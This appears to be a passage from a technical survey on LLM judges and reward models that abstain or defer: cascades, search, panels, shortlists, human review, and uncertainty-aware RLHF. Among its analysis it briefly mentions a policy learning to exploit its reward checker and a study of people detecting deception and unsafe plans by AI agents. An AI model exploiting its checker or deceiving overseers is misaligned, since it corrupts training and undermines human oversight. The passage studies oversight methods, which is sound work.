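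$$\text{system error} = \phi r + (1-\phi)h, \qquad \text{cost per item} = k_1 + (1-\phi)k_2.$$

The error rate $h$ applies only to the withheld items, which tend to be harder than average. In the earlier example, the judge makes 35 errors on the 700 comparisons it accepts and would have made 85 on the other 300. Suppose a stronger judge would make 70 errors on all 1,000 comparisons, 60 of them on the withheld 300. The two-stage system then makes 95 errors (35 + 60). A developer who applied the stronger judge's average error rate of 7% to the withheld items would have predicted only 56 (35 + 21).

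This system makes fewer errors than the first judge alone (120) but more than the stronger judge alone (70). It would beat the stronger judge only if the first judge made fewer errors than the stronger one on the items it accepts. Here the first judge makes 35 errors on those items and the stronger judge would make 10, so the only benefit over using the stronger judge alone is a lower cost. If the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per item, the system costs 35% as much as using the stronger judge for every item.

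### From a cheap judge to a stronger one

Jung and colleagues built a cascade of three judges. Each item goes first to the cheapest judge and moves to the next only if the current one abstains. If the last judge abstains too, the item gets no verdict. The developer sets the judges' thresholds in the same order, using the whole calibration set for the first judge and, for each later judge, only the calibration items on which all earlier judges abstained.

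The guarantee for a single judge extends to the cascade. With three judges, the developer tests each at $\delta/3$ instead of $\delta$, so the chance that any of them exceeds the target risk is at most $\delta$. The cascade's selective risk is a weighted average of the judges' selective risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The stricter tests require more labels. For a target risk of 10% and $\delta = 0.1$, each judge needs at least 33 error-free accepted verdicts, compared with 22 for a judge used alone.

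The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which are now well behind newer models, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current judges. On TL;DR summaries, the cascade had 55.7% coverage and met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of runs. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 raised coverage to 89.6% but met the target in only 42.0% of runs. A cascade that used this uncalibrated cutoff for all three judges never met the target. Mistral-7B supplied 59.6% of the verdicts that cascade accepted, so Mistral-7B's overconfidence is a likely cause.

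On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80%, the calibrated cascade covered 79.1% of comparisons, and the two cheaper judges supplied 88.1% of the accepted verdicts. GPT-4's share of the verdicts understates its workload, because it also ran on every comparison that ended without one. It supplied verdicts on about 9% of all comparisons and abstained on another 21%, so it ran on about 30%. The same calculation gives about 69% for TL;DR.

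The confidence signal also adds to the cost, since Simulated Annotators sends each judge several prompts. With an 85% target on Chatbot Arena, the cascade's calls to OpenAI's models cost 0.66 times as much as running GPT-4 once on all the data when each judge received one prompt, and 2.85 times as much when each received five. The extra prompts raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%. A cascade without GPT-4 could still meet an 80% target, with 68.3% coverage and at 12.6% of the cost of running GPT-4 once on all the data. GPT-4 without abstention met that target in only 13.9% of runs.

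*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades of newer judges on nine datasets. On seven of them, a cascade could match the most accurate LLM judge in its comparison group at less than half the cost, from 5.6% on RiceChem to 46.8% on FED-Turn. Accuracy improved much less. On HelpSteer2, the best cascade of stronger judges beat the best single judge in its group by 3.7 percentage points, but that judge was weak on this dataset. The cascade was 3.0 points less accurate than the best single judge from any group when the thresholds came from separate data, and cascades were less accurate than the best single judge from any group on seven of the nine datasets. The paper's subtitle describes the judges as "wrong in the same places", which would explain the result, because a second judge can't correct an error it shares with the first.

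### Searching before abstaining

Another option is to give the uncertain judge more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a judge reads a factual question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is true or false without seeing a reference answer. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of its probabilities for the two verdicts. The system has three steps:

1. It accepts the judge's first verdict if the uncertainty is at most $t_1$.
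2. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and asks the judge again. It accepts the second verdict if the uncertainty is at most $t_2$.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains.

The table gives results for answers written by Qwen3-8B, with a maximum selective risk of 20%. The accuracy columns show how often the judge is right when it has to give a verdict on every item.

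| Judge and questions | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Coverage, no search | Coverage, search if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 68% | 78% | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 47% | 84% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 78% | 86% | 87% | 100% |

Much of the gain comes from better verdicts rather than better abstention. On PopQA and TriviaQA, a judge that always searched would have an error rate below 20% without abstaining. Coverage was lower for answers from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B, and the best judge covered only 53% of those answers on HotpotQA.

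A control experiment suggests that the search results account for only part of the gain in coverage. With Qwen3-8B as the judge on HotpotQA, coverage was 5% without a second attempt and 74% with search. When the system used the second prompt but left the space for search results blank, coverage was 57%. The paper states that versions without search reached at most 7%, but its results for the blank version contradict this. On TriviaQA, the blank version raised coverage from 59% to 83%, and search raised it to 100%. At a stricter 10% target on HotpotQA, coverage was 9% with the blank version and 4% with the full system.

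The system also searches more often than it needs to. Qwen3-14B could have accepted at least 84% of TriviaQA verdicts without searching, but the joint thresholds accepted only about 45% at the first step and sent the rest to search. The procedure chooses the pair of thresholds with the highest total coverage and assigns no cost to a search, so a developer who pays for each search would need to add one. Searching raised the judge's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items. If the judge is confidently wrong at the first step, the system accepts the verdict without searching.

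The paper proves its guarantee for a fixed pair of thresholds, but the main experiments search over pairs without correcting for the search, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. With 1,000 calibration items, each threshold can take up to 1,000 values, which gives up to a million pairs. The paper's corrected variant divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs, which can lower it from 0.05 to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. If a pair accepts 820 calibration verdicts, the highest observed error rate that can pass a 20% target then falls from about 18% to about 13%.

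The correction has little effect on easy questions and a large one on hard ones. These are the coverages for Qwen3-8B at a 20% target:

| Questions | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |

This correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same items. The alternative described earlier, testing the chosen pair once on separate labels, would probably preserve much more coverage on the harder questions.

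A search engine can also return different pages later. The researchers repeated the TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months after the first ones. On average, the old and new top-three lists shared less than a third of their entries, counting both page and rank. The old thresholds still kept the error rate within every target.

### Panels of judges

A panel asks several judges about every comparison and combines their verdicts, so it costs more than a cascade but can reduce the influence of a confident judge's errors. Cheng and colleagues tested panels on PANEL, their dataset of 1,800 pairs of dialogue replies. Three people labelled each pair and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

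Each judge's score is the probability it assigns to the first reply, minus 0.5. The judge votes for the first reply if its score is above a threshold $\lambda$, votes for the second if the score is below $-\lambda$, and otherwise abstains. A panel of three returns a verdict when at least two judges vote for the same reply.

A shared threshold works badly when the judges use different ranges of scores. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one model needs a threshold of about 0.05 and another needs 0.20. If the shared threshold is 0.20 and one judge's scores stay between -0.15 and 0.15, that judge always abstains, and the panel can accept a pair only if the other two agree. Averaging the scores has a similar problem because the judge with the widest range has the most influence.

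Calibrating a separate threshold for each judge solves this problem but breaks the risk guarantee. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10 wrong verdicts per 100 pairs, or 30 wrong votes in total. A wrong panel verdict needs only two wrong votes, so the panel could return up to 15 wrong verdicts. In the experiments, panels calibrated this way had joint risks of 11.8%, 13.9% and 15.4% on the three dialogue sources, all above the 10% target.

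The proposed solution, MC³, calibrates each judge separately only to find the ratios between their thresholds. It then multiplies all the thresholds by the smallest factor $t$ at which the panel as a whole meets the target on the calibration set. For example, if $t$ is 1.2, separate thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 become 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24. On social chat, MC³ accepted 46.2% of pairs, compared with 36.4% for voting with a shared threshold and 39.6% for averaging scores.

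The proof assumes the ratios are fixed in advance, but MC³ estimates them from the same calibration data it uses to choose $t$. Estimating the ratios on separate labelled data would satisfy this assumption. In the experiments, the observed risk stayed below 10%.

Using different models did not improve the panels in these tests. A panel that asked one model three times, with different prompts and random seeds, accepted 49.5% of social-chat pairs, more than MC³ did with three different models. Its verdicts on all pairs were also more accurate than those of the mixed panels that voted with a shared threshold (73.2% vs. 67.7%). The mixed panels included weaker judges, which may have outweighed any benefit from diversity. The 10% target limits only joint risk, the share of all pairs that are both accepted and judged wrongly. This was 9.7% for the same-model panel, so about one in five of its accepted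 verdicts was wrong (9.7/49.5).

### Returning a shortlist

A judge that can't certify the best of many answers may still be able to rule out most of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* uses this to build shortlists from sets of 5, 10 or 20 answers. It ranks the answers in each calibration set and records the rank of the one people preferred. With 999 calibration sets and a 10% limit on misses, the shortlist length $k$ is the 900th smallest of these ranks, so three places are enough if the preferred answer is in the top three in at least 900 sets. For exchangeable data, a new shortlist of this length contains the preferred answer with probability at least 90%.

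The judge then picks the top answer on the shortlist if it leads the others by a large enough margin. Otherwise the judge abstains, and the shortlist can go to a stronger judge or a person, who has perhaps three answers to read instead of ten.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all sets, so it may not hold for the shortlists that people receive. Suppose the judge picks a winner in 70% of sets, and the shortlist omits the preferred answer in 4% of those. If the overall miss rate is 10%, the shortlist omits the preferred answer in 24% of the remaining sets, which go to people. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can't correct those misses.

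On sets of ten TL;DR summaries, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 58% when it had to choose every time. With an agreement target of 81%, the two-stage method covered 70% of sets and met the target in 96.8% of runs. The paper reports 56% coverage and a 76.4% success rate for a one-stage method that uses the same confidence score, but the one-stage figures are inconsistent with each other. Agreement averaged 85% across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With that average and spread, at most about a sixth of runs could fall below 81%, even allowing for rounding, yet the reported failure rate is 23.6%. The two-stage method's advantage is therefore uncertain.

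In the same paper, a cascade of two-stage judges, from Llama-3-8B through Llama-3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B, covered 81% of the TL;DR sets and met the target in 94.2% of runs. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, ran on about 42% of the sets. The paper's figure of fewer than 30% leaves out the sets on which that model abstained.

### What reaches the people

People usually review whatever the automated stages can't settle, and their time is limited. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured the effect of such a review at Google DeepMind. An AI rater with web search judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. It rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that agreed with the majority. People also rated every sentence, so the researchers could calculate the result of using the human majority vote wherever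 the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. The error counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI errors | Human errors | Errors of the combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 | 292 | 125 |
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 111 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 372 | 205 |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. Sending those sentences to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People also found them harder, with an error rate of 29% compared with 18% on the rest. A developer who assumed the average human error rate of 19% would have expected 54 human errors instead of 80. The gain may be slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

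The raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 on average. Reviewing 280 sentences therefore takes about 61 hours, compared with about 420 hours for all 1,918. The review removes 31 errors, or about one for every two hours of work. For 100,000 sentences, the same policy would send about 14,600 to people, who would need about 3,200 hours to review them.

A team without that much time could collect one rating per sentence, which would take about 580 hours. Over the whole dataset, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote. If individual ratings were also 5.5 percentage points less accurate than the majority vote on the doubtful sentences, they would be about 66% accurate, still higher than the AI's 60.5%. System accuracy would then be about 88.5%, so the team would get half of the improvement in less than a fifth of the hours.

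Showing reviewers the search results and quotations the AI had found raised the system's accuracy to 91.3%. Reviewers relied too much on the AI when they also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as reviewers gained experience, so a developer would need to keep measuring that benefit.

Human review may help much less on other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, from tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either was right would have given 78.0%. But the methods tested for choosing between human and AI answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate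 than the better source alone, even when the researchers used the test results to pick the best method for each setup.

Part of the difficulty was finding the models' errors. Stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Another part was that people were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Even so, people's errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other, so people could in principle correct more mistakes than a second model could.

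People made those corrections less often when they had AI assistance. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, they were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Their accuracy on the items it got right rose by 7.3 percentage points, so overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. On unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the assistance caused the differences.

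## Reward models that abstain or defer

Like an LLM judge, a reward model needs a confidence score before it can abstain. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, the most common way to get this score is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models on the same preferences and treat a wide spread in their scores as a sign of uncertainty. The spread can be a very misleading measure of uncertainty when the models score answers one at a time, because preference data don't fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt.

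### Disagreement that means nothing

Suppose two reward models score the answers to two prompts. On the first prompt, one model scores every answer 5 points higher than the other does. On the second prompt, the models' scores cover the same range, but they rank the answers differently.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
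| Prompt 1, A minus B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, answer A | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 2, answer B | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 2, A minus B | 1 | −1 | 1.4 |

If the ensemble abstained whenever the scores for an answer had a standard deviation above 1, it would abstain on the first pair, even though both models give answer A a 73% chance of winning, and accept the second, where they disagree about the winner. More preference data wouldn't remove the 5-point offset between the models' scores, since both models fit the data on the first prompt equally well. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that the uncertainty of a single score isn't well defined when a model learns only from comparisons.

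One solution is to measure the spread of the difference between two scores, in which any offset cancels. Another is to centre the scores during training. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. On the first prompt, the penalty is 9 for the first model's scores and 169 for the second's. Both models can reduce it to zero, without changing the gap, by moving their scores to 0.5 and −0.5. The paper calls this step crucial and says that developers often overlook it. Centring makes the spread more meaningful, but it doesn't turn the score into a measure of absolute quality, because two excellent answers and two terrible ones would both be centred on zero.

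Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, checked whether offsets explain the disagreement in a real ensemble. They trained ten output layers on top of one frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, using about 50,000 preference pairs. On preferred answers from RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores averaged above 4 in every category. The variance of the score differences was also substantial, so the models didn't differ by offsets alone.

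The standard deviation still doesn't show how often the models disagreed about the winner. Score differences of 2 and 6 have a standard deviation of 2.8, but both favour the same answer. The researchers also trained the output layers for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may come from the layers' random starting weights. Because all ten models use the same internal representation, a flaw in it can lead them to agree on a wrong answer.

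### Doubt from too little data

Xu and colleagues avoid the offset by training a model that takes both answers as input and predicts the difference in reward. They also separate uncertainty caused by disagreement among people from uncertainty caused by having few similar pairs in the training data. More training data could reduce only the second kind.

Their method has a special output layer called a Gaussian process, which tracks how far a new input lies from the training data. They also constrain the rest of the network so that dissimilar pairs tend to stay far apart in its internal representation. If $\phi$ is the vector of features that the output layer computes for a pair, the model returns

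$$g = \phi^\top \beta, \qquad u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g/u).$$

The weights $\beta$ come from ordinary training on preferences, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from one more pass through the training data and is small in directions that many training pairs cover. So $u$ is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones, and a larger $u$ moves the probability towards 50%.

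Suppose one pair has $g = 2$ and $u = 1.4$, and another has $g = 0.1$ and $u = 1.05$. The model gives the first answer an 81% chance in the first pair and a 52% chance in the second. With a threshold of 1.35 on $u$, it would send only the first pair to a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues chose $u$ as the signal because a stronger judge probably can't help much with a question on which people disagree.

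This makes sense for deferral but not for abstention. A model that abstains to keep its selective risk low should withhold its verdict on the second pair first, because that verdict is wrong 48% of the time, whatever the cause. A value of $g$ near zero, like any small score gap, doesn't prove that people are divided.

### Routing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues trained this model on 6,766 preference pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. The special output layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They tested the model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, where the pairs differ subtly in content and their style can mislead the scorer. When they divided the pairs into tenths by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose on both benchmarks. Uncertainty was also higher on both benchmarks than on the training data.

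The stronger judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table compares sending it the most uncertain pairs with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
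| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending about a quarter of the pairs to the judge gives two thirds of the improvement from sending all of them. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share gives only 43% of the improvement, and the reward model often makes errors there with low uncertainty. On the hardest third of RM-Bench, the reward model alone is 44.9% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Routing 44.1% of all pairs to the judge raises this to only 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone.

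In one category, safety, sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge gave lower accuracy (90.0%) than sending a random selection (91.6%), with 42.5% of RewardBench pairs sent in both cases. In the chat category, routing by uncertainty reached 98.3%, higher than the 95.5% the judge scored alone, so the reward model and the judge must each have been right on some pairs that the other got wrong.

The uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. Sending it the most uncertain 24.1% of RewardBench took 540 seconds, compared with 361 for a random selection of the same size. Even so, routing by uncertainty reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

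Random routing is a weak baseline, however. The obvious alternative is to route the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, which needs no special output layer. The main experiments don't include this alternative, so they don't show whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps.

### The effect on the trained model

The same researchers also used routing while training a language model. Their reinforcement learning method, RLOO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely. With $K$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is its average lead over the others:

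$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\big(r_i - r_j\big).$$

Since the formula contains only differences in reward, a pairwise model can supply all its inputs. When the model is too uncertain about a pair, the judge decides it, and the training program converts the verdict into a difference in reward, which is zero for a tie and a large fixed number for a win.

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 are tests in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. With four answers per prompt and about 20,000 prompts, the trained models scored as follows, with the AlpacaEval scores corrected for answer length.

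| Comparisons sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Most uncertain 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Random 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Most uncertain 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Routing by uncertainty did best on both tests, but the gains are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. On Arena-Hard, sending a random 6.4% of comparisons to a better judge lowered the win rate by 1.6 points, a change as large as most of the gains. On MT-Bench, the model with the smaller random selection scored slightly higher than the one with the smaller uncertainty-based selection.

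The drop could be chance, but the way the program converts verdicts may contribute. If it treats a win as 99% certain, the judge's verdict counts as a difference of 4.6, while a reward model that is 73% sure supplies a difference of 1. Deferring a pair therefore also changes how much it counts, and a few verdicts from the judge can outweigh the other comparisons in the group. A developer could avoid this by asking the judge for a probability.

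### Accuracy at lower coverage

Few studies report what happens to a reward model's accuracy when it withholds its least certain verdicts. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do so at four levels of coverage. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a reward, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this 32 times for one answer gives 32 possible rewards. To compare two answers, the system estimates the probability $p$ that a reward drawn for one exceeds a reward drawn for the other. The uncertainty is

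$$U = 1 - |2p-1|,$$

which is 0 when one answer always wins and 1 when each wins half the time. When the model picks the best of many answers, the uncertainty is the probability that the runner-up beats the winner.

The table converts their accuracies into selective risks. The last column, calculated from these, gives the error rate among the most uncertain 30% of items.

| Task | 100% coverage | 90% | 80% | 70% | Withheld 30% |
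|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 19.2% | 16.4% | 14.0% | 11.9% | 36% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 26.0% | 23.7% | 22.4% | 21.5% | 37% |
| Maths, best of many | 49.2% | 46.9% | 44.6% | 43.0% | 64% |
| Academic subjects, best of many | 39.1% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 44% |
| Programming, best of many | 30.6% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33% |

The uncertainty is useful for helpfulness, where withheld verdicts are wrong three times as often as accepted ones. For programming, it is barely better than withholding 30% of items at random. Harmlessness is more worrying because more than a fifth of verdicts are still wrong at 70% coverage. The main results also omit the simplest signal, the gap between the two average rewards, so it's unclear how much the full set of possible rewards adds.

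Drawing the two rewards independently can bring back the offset problem when some raters are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient rater gives two answers 4 and 3, and a strict rater gives them 2 and 1. Both raters prefer the first answer. But a model that had learned each answer's ratings perfectly would put the first answer ahead in only 75% of independent draws, because it would sometimes compare the strict rater's 2 with the lenient rater's 3. The uncertainty would then be 0.5.

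*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results at only one level of coverage, 50%. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a range for each one. On the half of HelpSteer answers with the narrowest ranges, the model's mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.611 for a model without an uncertainty estimate on randomly chosen answers. The two models may also differ in overall accuracy, so selecting answers with narrow ranges may not account for all of the improvement.

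Reward-model benchmarks usually report accuracy when the model must choose on every pair, and risk-coverage curves are rare even in papers about uncertainty. *RewardUQ* measures one point on such a curve. It calls a verdict confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers don't overlap, then counts confident correct verdicts and confident errors. These two shares add up to the coverage, and the share of confident errors is the joint risk. The paper then merges the two shares into a ranking score, from which a developer can't recover the selective risk.

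No method was best throughout by that score. Starting from a model already tuned to score answers made a large difference for methods that train only a small output layer. A developer could also estimate a risk-coverage curve from Xu and colleagues' accuracies by tenth, taking running averages from the most certain tenth to the least to get selective risk at ten levels of coverage. None of these four studies includes AURC or AUGRC in its main results, so their confidence scores are hard to compare with each other or with those of LLM judges.

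### When no answer is good enough

Another way to fix the zero point is to let annotators reject all the answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this the outside option and give it a score of exactly zero. With $J$ answers, the probability that an annotator chooses answer $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}},$$

where the 1 in the denominator represents the outside option, since $e^0 = 1$. If two answers score 2 and 1, the annotator chooses the first 67% of the time, the second 24%, and neither 9%. Subtracting 5 from both scores makes the probability of "neither" 94%. The first answer would still beat the second 73% of the time in a straight comparison, so ordinary preference data couldn't distinguish these cases. With the outside option, they can.

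A difference of 5 between the scores of two reward models trained this way would no longer be a harmless offset, because the models would differ on whether the answers are acceptable. The zero point can still vary between prompts, because people may demand more from an answer to a factual question than from a poem. A score of 1 therefore means "better than this prompt requires" rather than a fixed level of quality.

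Choosing the outside option means rejecting an answer, not abstaining from judging it, so a reward model trained with this option still judges every answer and has 100% coverage. Its predictions are least certain for answers that score near zero, where it estimates about a 50% chance that a person would choose the answer over rejecting it. To be at least 90% confident in each verdict, a developer could approve answers that score above 2.2, reject those below −2.2 and send the rest to a person.

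Rho and Lee tested their method on generated movie reviews. A sentiment classifier with random noise added to its scores replaced human annotators. A review was acceptable if the classifier scored it as more positive than negative. The system generated several reviews for each prompt and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 32 raised the number of unacceptable reviews it approved from 104 to 210, because the reward model had more chances to overrate a bad one.

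The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that on difficult prompts 90% of candidates score below zero. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one scores above zero is 81% ($1 - 0.9^{16}$), compared with 10% for a single candidate. To bring that chance back to 10%, the system must approve only reviews that score above the 99.3rd percentile ($0.9^{1/16} \approx 0.993$). With such thresholds and the 32 candidates split into two batches of 16, the system approved 63 unacceptable reviews, down from 210.

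Part of this 70% reduction comes from approving less. The share of approved reviews that were acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%, so selective risk fell from 12.0% to 5.7%. Together with the error counts, these rates imply that the number of approvals fell from about 1,750 to 1,105. Withholding that many approvals at random would already have reduced the errors to about 133. (The paper says it used 1,000 prompts, which can't be right if all these figures are.)

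Real annotators may use the option less consistently than a classifier. Data from HelpSteer2-Preference could help test this because its annotators were allowed to mark a pair as having no valid answer, though its developers removed those pairs before training.

### What training does with a missing score

The simplest way to handle an abstention is to set the missing reward to zero, but that can still push training toward or away from the answer. Suppose three answers in a group earn a reward of 1 and the reward model abstains on the fourth. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so a reward of zero gives the fourth answer an advantage of −1.73. Training would make that answer much less likely, as if the reward model had judged it bad. If the other three had scored −1, the same zero would make the fourth answer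 the best in the group. When scores have no fixed zero point, it is therefore arbitrary whether an abstention penalizes or rewards an answer.

*TRUER* (2026) avoids this by abstaining on the whole group. For each question, the system samples several responses and checks the most common final answer. If the checker explicitly rejects that answer, the system tries the second most common. If the checker accepts neither, every response gets a reward of zero. Each reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the language model learns nothing directly from that question. Abstaining avoids giving a wrong reward, but the model improves only on the kinds of question the checker can resolve. The model also gets no signal to avoid answers that confuse the checker, which matters if it is learning to exploit the checker.

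With pairwise rewards, the developer can drop a single comparison when the reward model abstains on it. Suppose an answer beats two others by 1 point each, and the model abstains on the comparison with a third. If the developer drops that comparison, the answer's average advantage is 1. Setting the difference to zero instead counts the comparison as a tie and lowers the average to 0.67. Christiano and colleagues likewise dropped pairs of clips that people couldn't compare.

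Pan and colleagues keep doubtful scores but give them less weight. If $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $s^2$ the estimated variance of the true rewards and $\nu_i$ the estimated noise variance of score $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\nu_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}.$$

A prompt that asks for a brief tip illustrates the problem. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one mistakenly scores 20. The four answers average 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one 1.66.

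The new formula shrinks the bad answer's advantage but leaves the good answer's negative, because its score of 8 is still below the average of 9. If only the score of 20 is noisy, with a noise variance of 96, the bad answer's advantage falls to 0.42 and the good answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.22. Dropping the score of 20 before taking the average would work better, because the other three scores average 5.3 and the good answer would be well above that. The experiments measured only how well the reward model predicts ratings, so they don't show whether a language model trained with this formula improves, although the abstract says it does.

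Another option is to penalize uncertainty, which trains the language model to avoid answers whose rewards are uncertain. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. Wang and colleagues tested this for choosing the best of several answers, where the system must always pick one, and it improved accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

Banerjee and colleagues penalize uncertainty during training. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the ensemble's scores, they maximize the average of

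$$r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Ordinary training has the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, but without the variance, so here the model pays more for favouring answers on which the ensemble disagrees. The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r/\sigma^2)$, but this can't be correct. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt would change which answers this policy favours, yet it doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective. The derivation leaves out the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. With it, the solution is

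$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-m(x)}{\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

where $m(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to 1. If one answer's variance is very large and the others' are moderate, its probability falls to about 37% ($1/e$) of its starting value, whatever its reward. The model therefore learns to avoid answers that the ensemble can't assess, including good ones of an unfamiliar kind.

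The researchers trained GPT-2 80 times with each objective and used a larger reward model as the reference for true quality. Average quality was about the same, but the share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. In six other setups, where a language model gave a range of scores for each answer, this share fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The paper reports all of these reductions as statistically significant, but three of the setups had reductions of only 5 to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with 80 runs per method.

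The variance may also have helped by making the penalty larger. Since the variance averaged more than 4 on the benchmark answers, the penalty for GPT-2 was probably several times stronger than in ordinary training. A uniformly stronger penalty would also keep the model closer to its starting point and make bad outcomes rarer. Without a control run that used such a penalty, the results don't show that aiming the penalty at uncertain answers helped.

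Finally, the developer can ask a person to label the pair. The reward model can also learn from that label, but the developer has to decide which pairs are worth the cost. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue against just choosing the pairs with the greatest uncertainty. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 4 ± 3 on one pair and 0.5 ± 1 on another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. A label is more useful on the second pair, where the range includes zero. Zhao and Jun report that methods based on this idea needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and simulated preferences.

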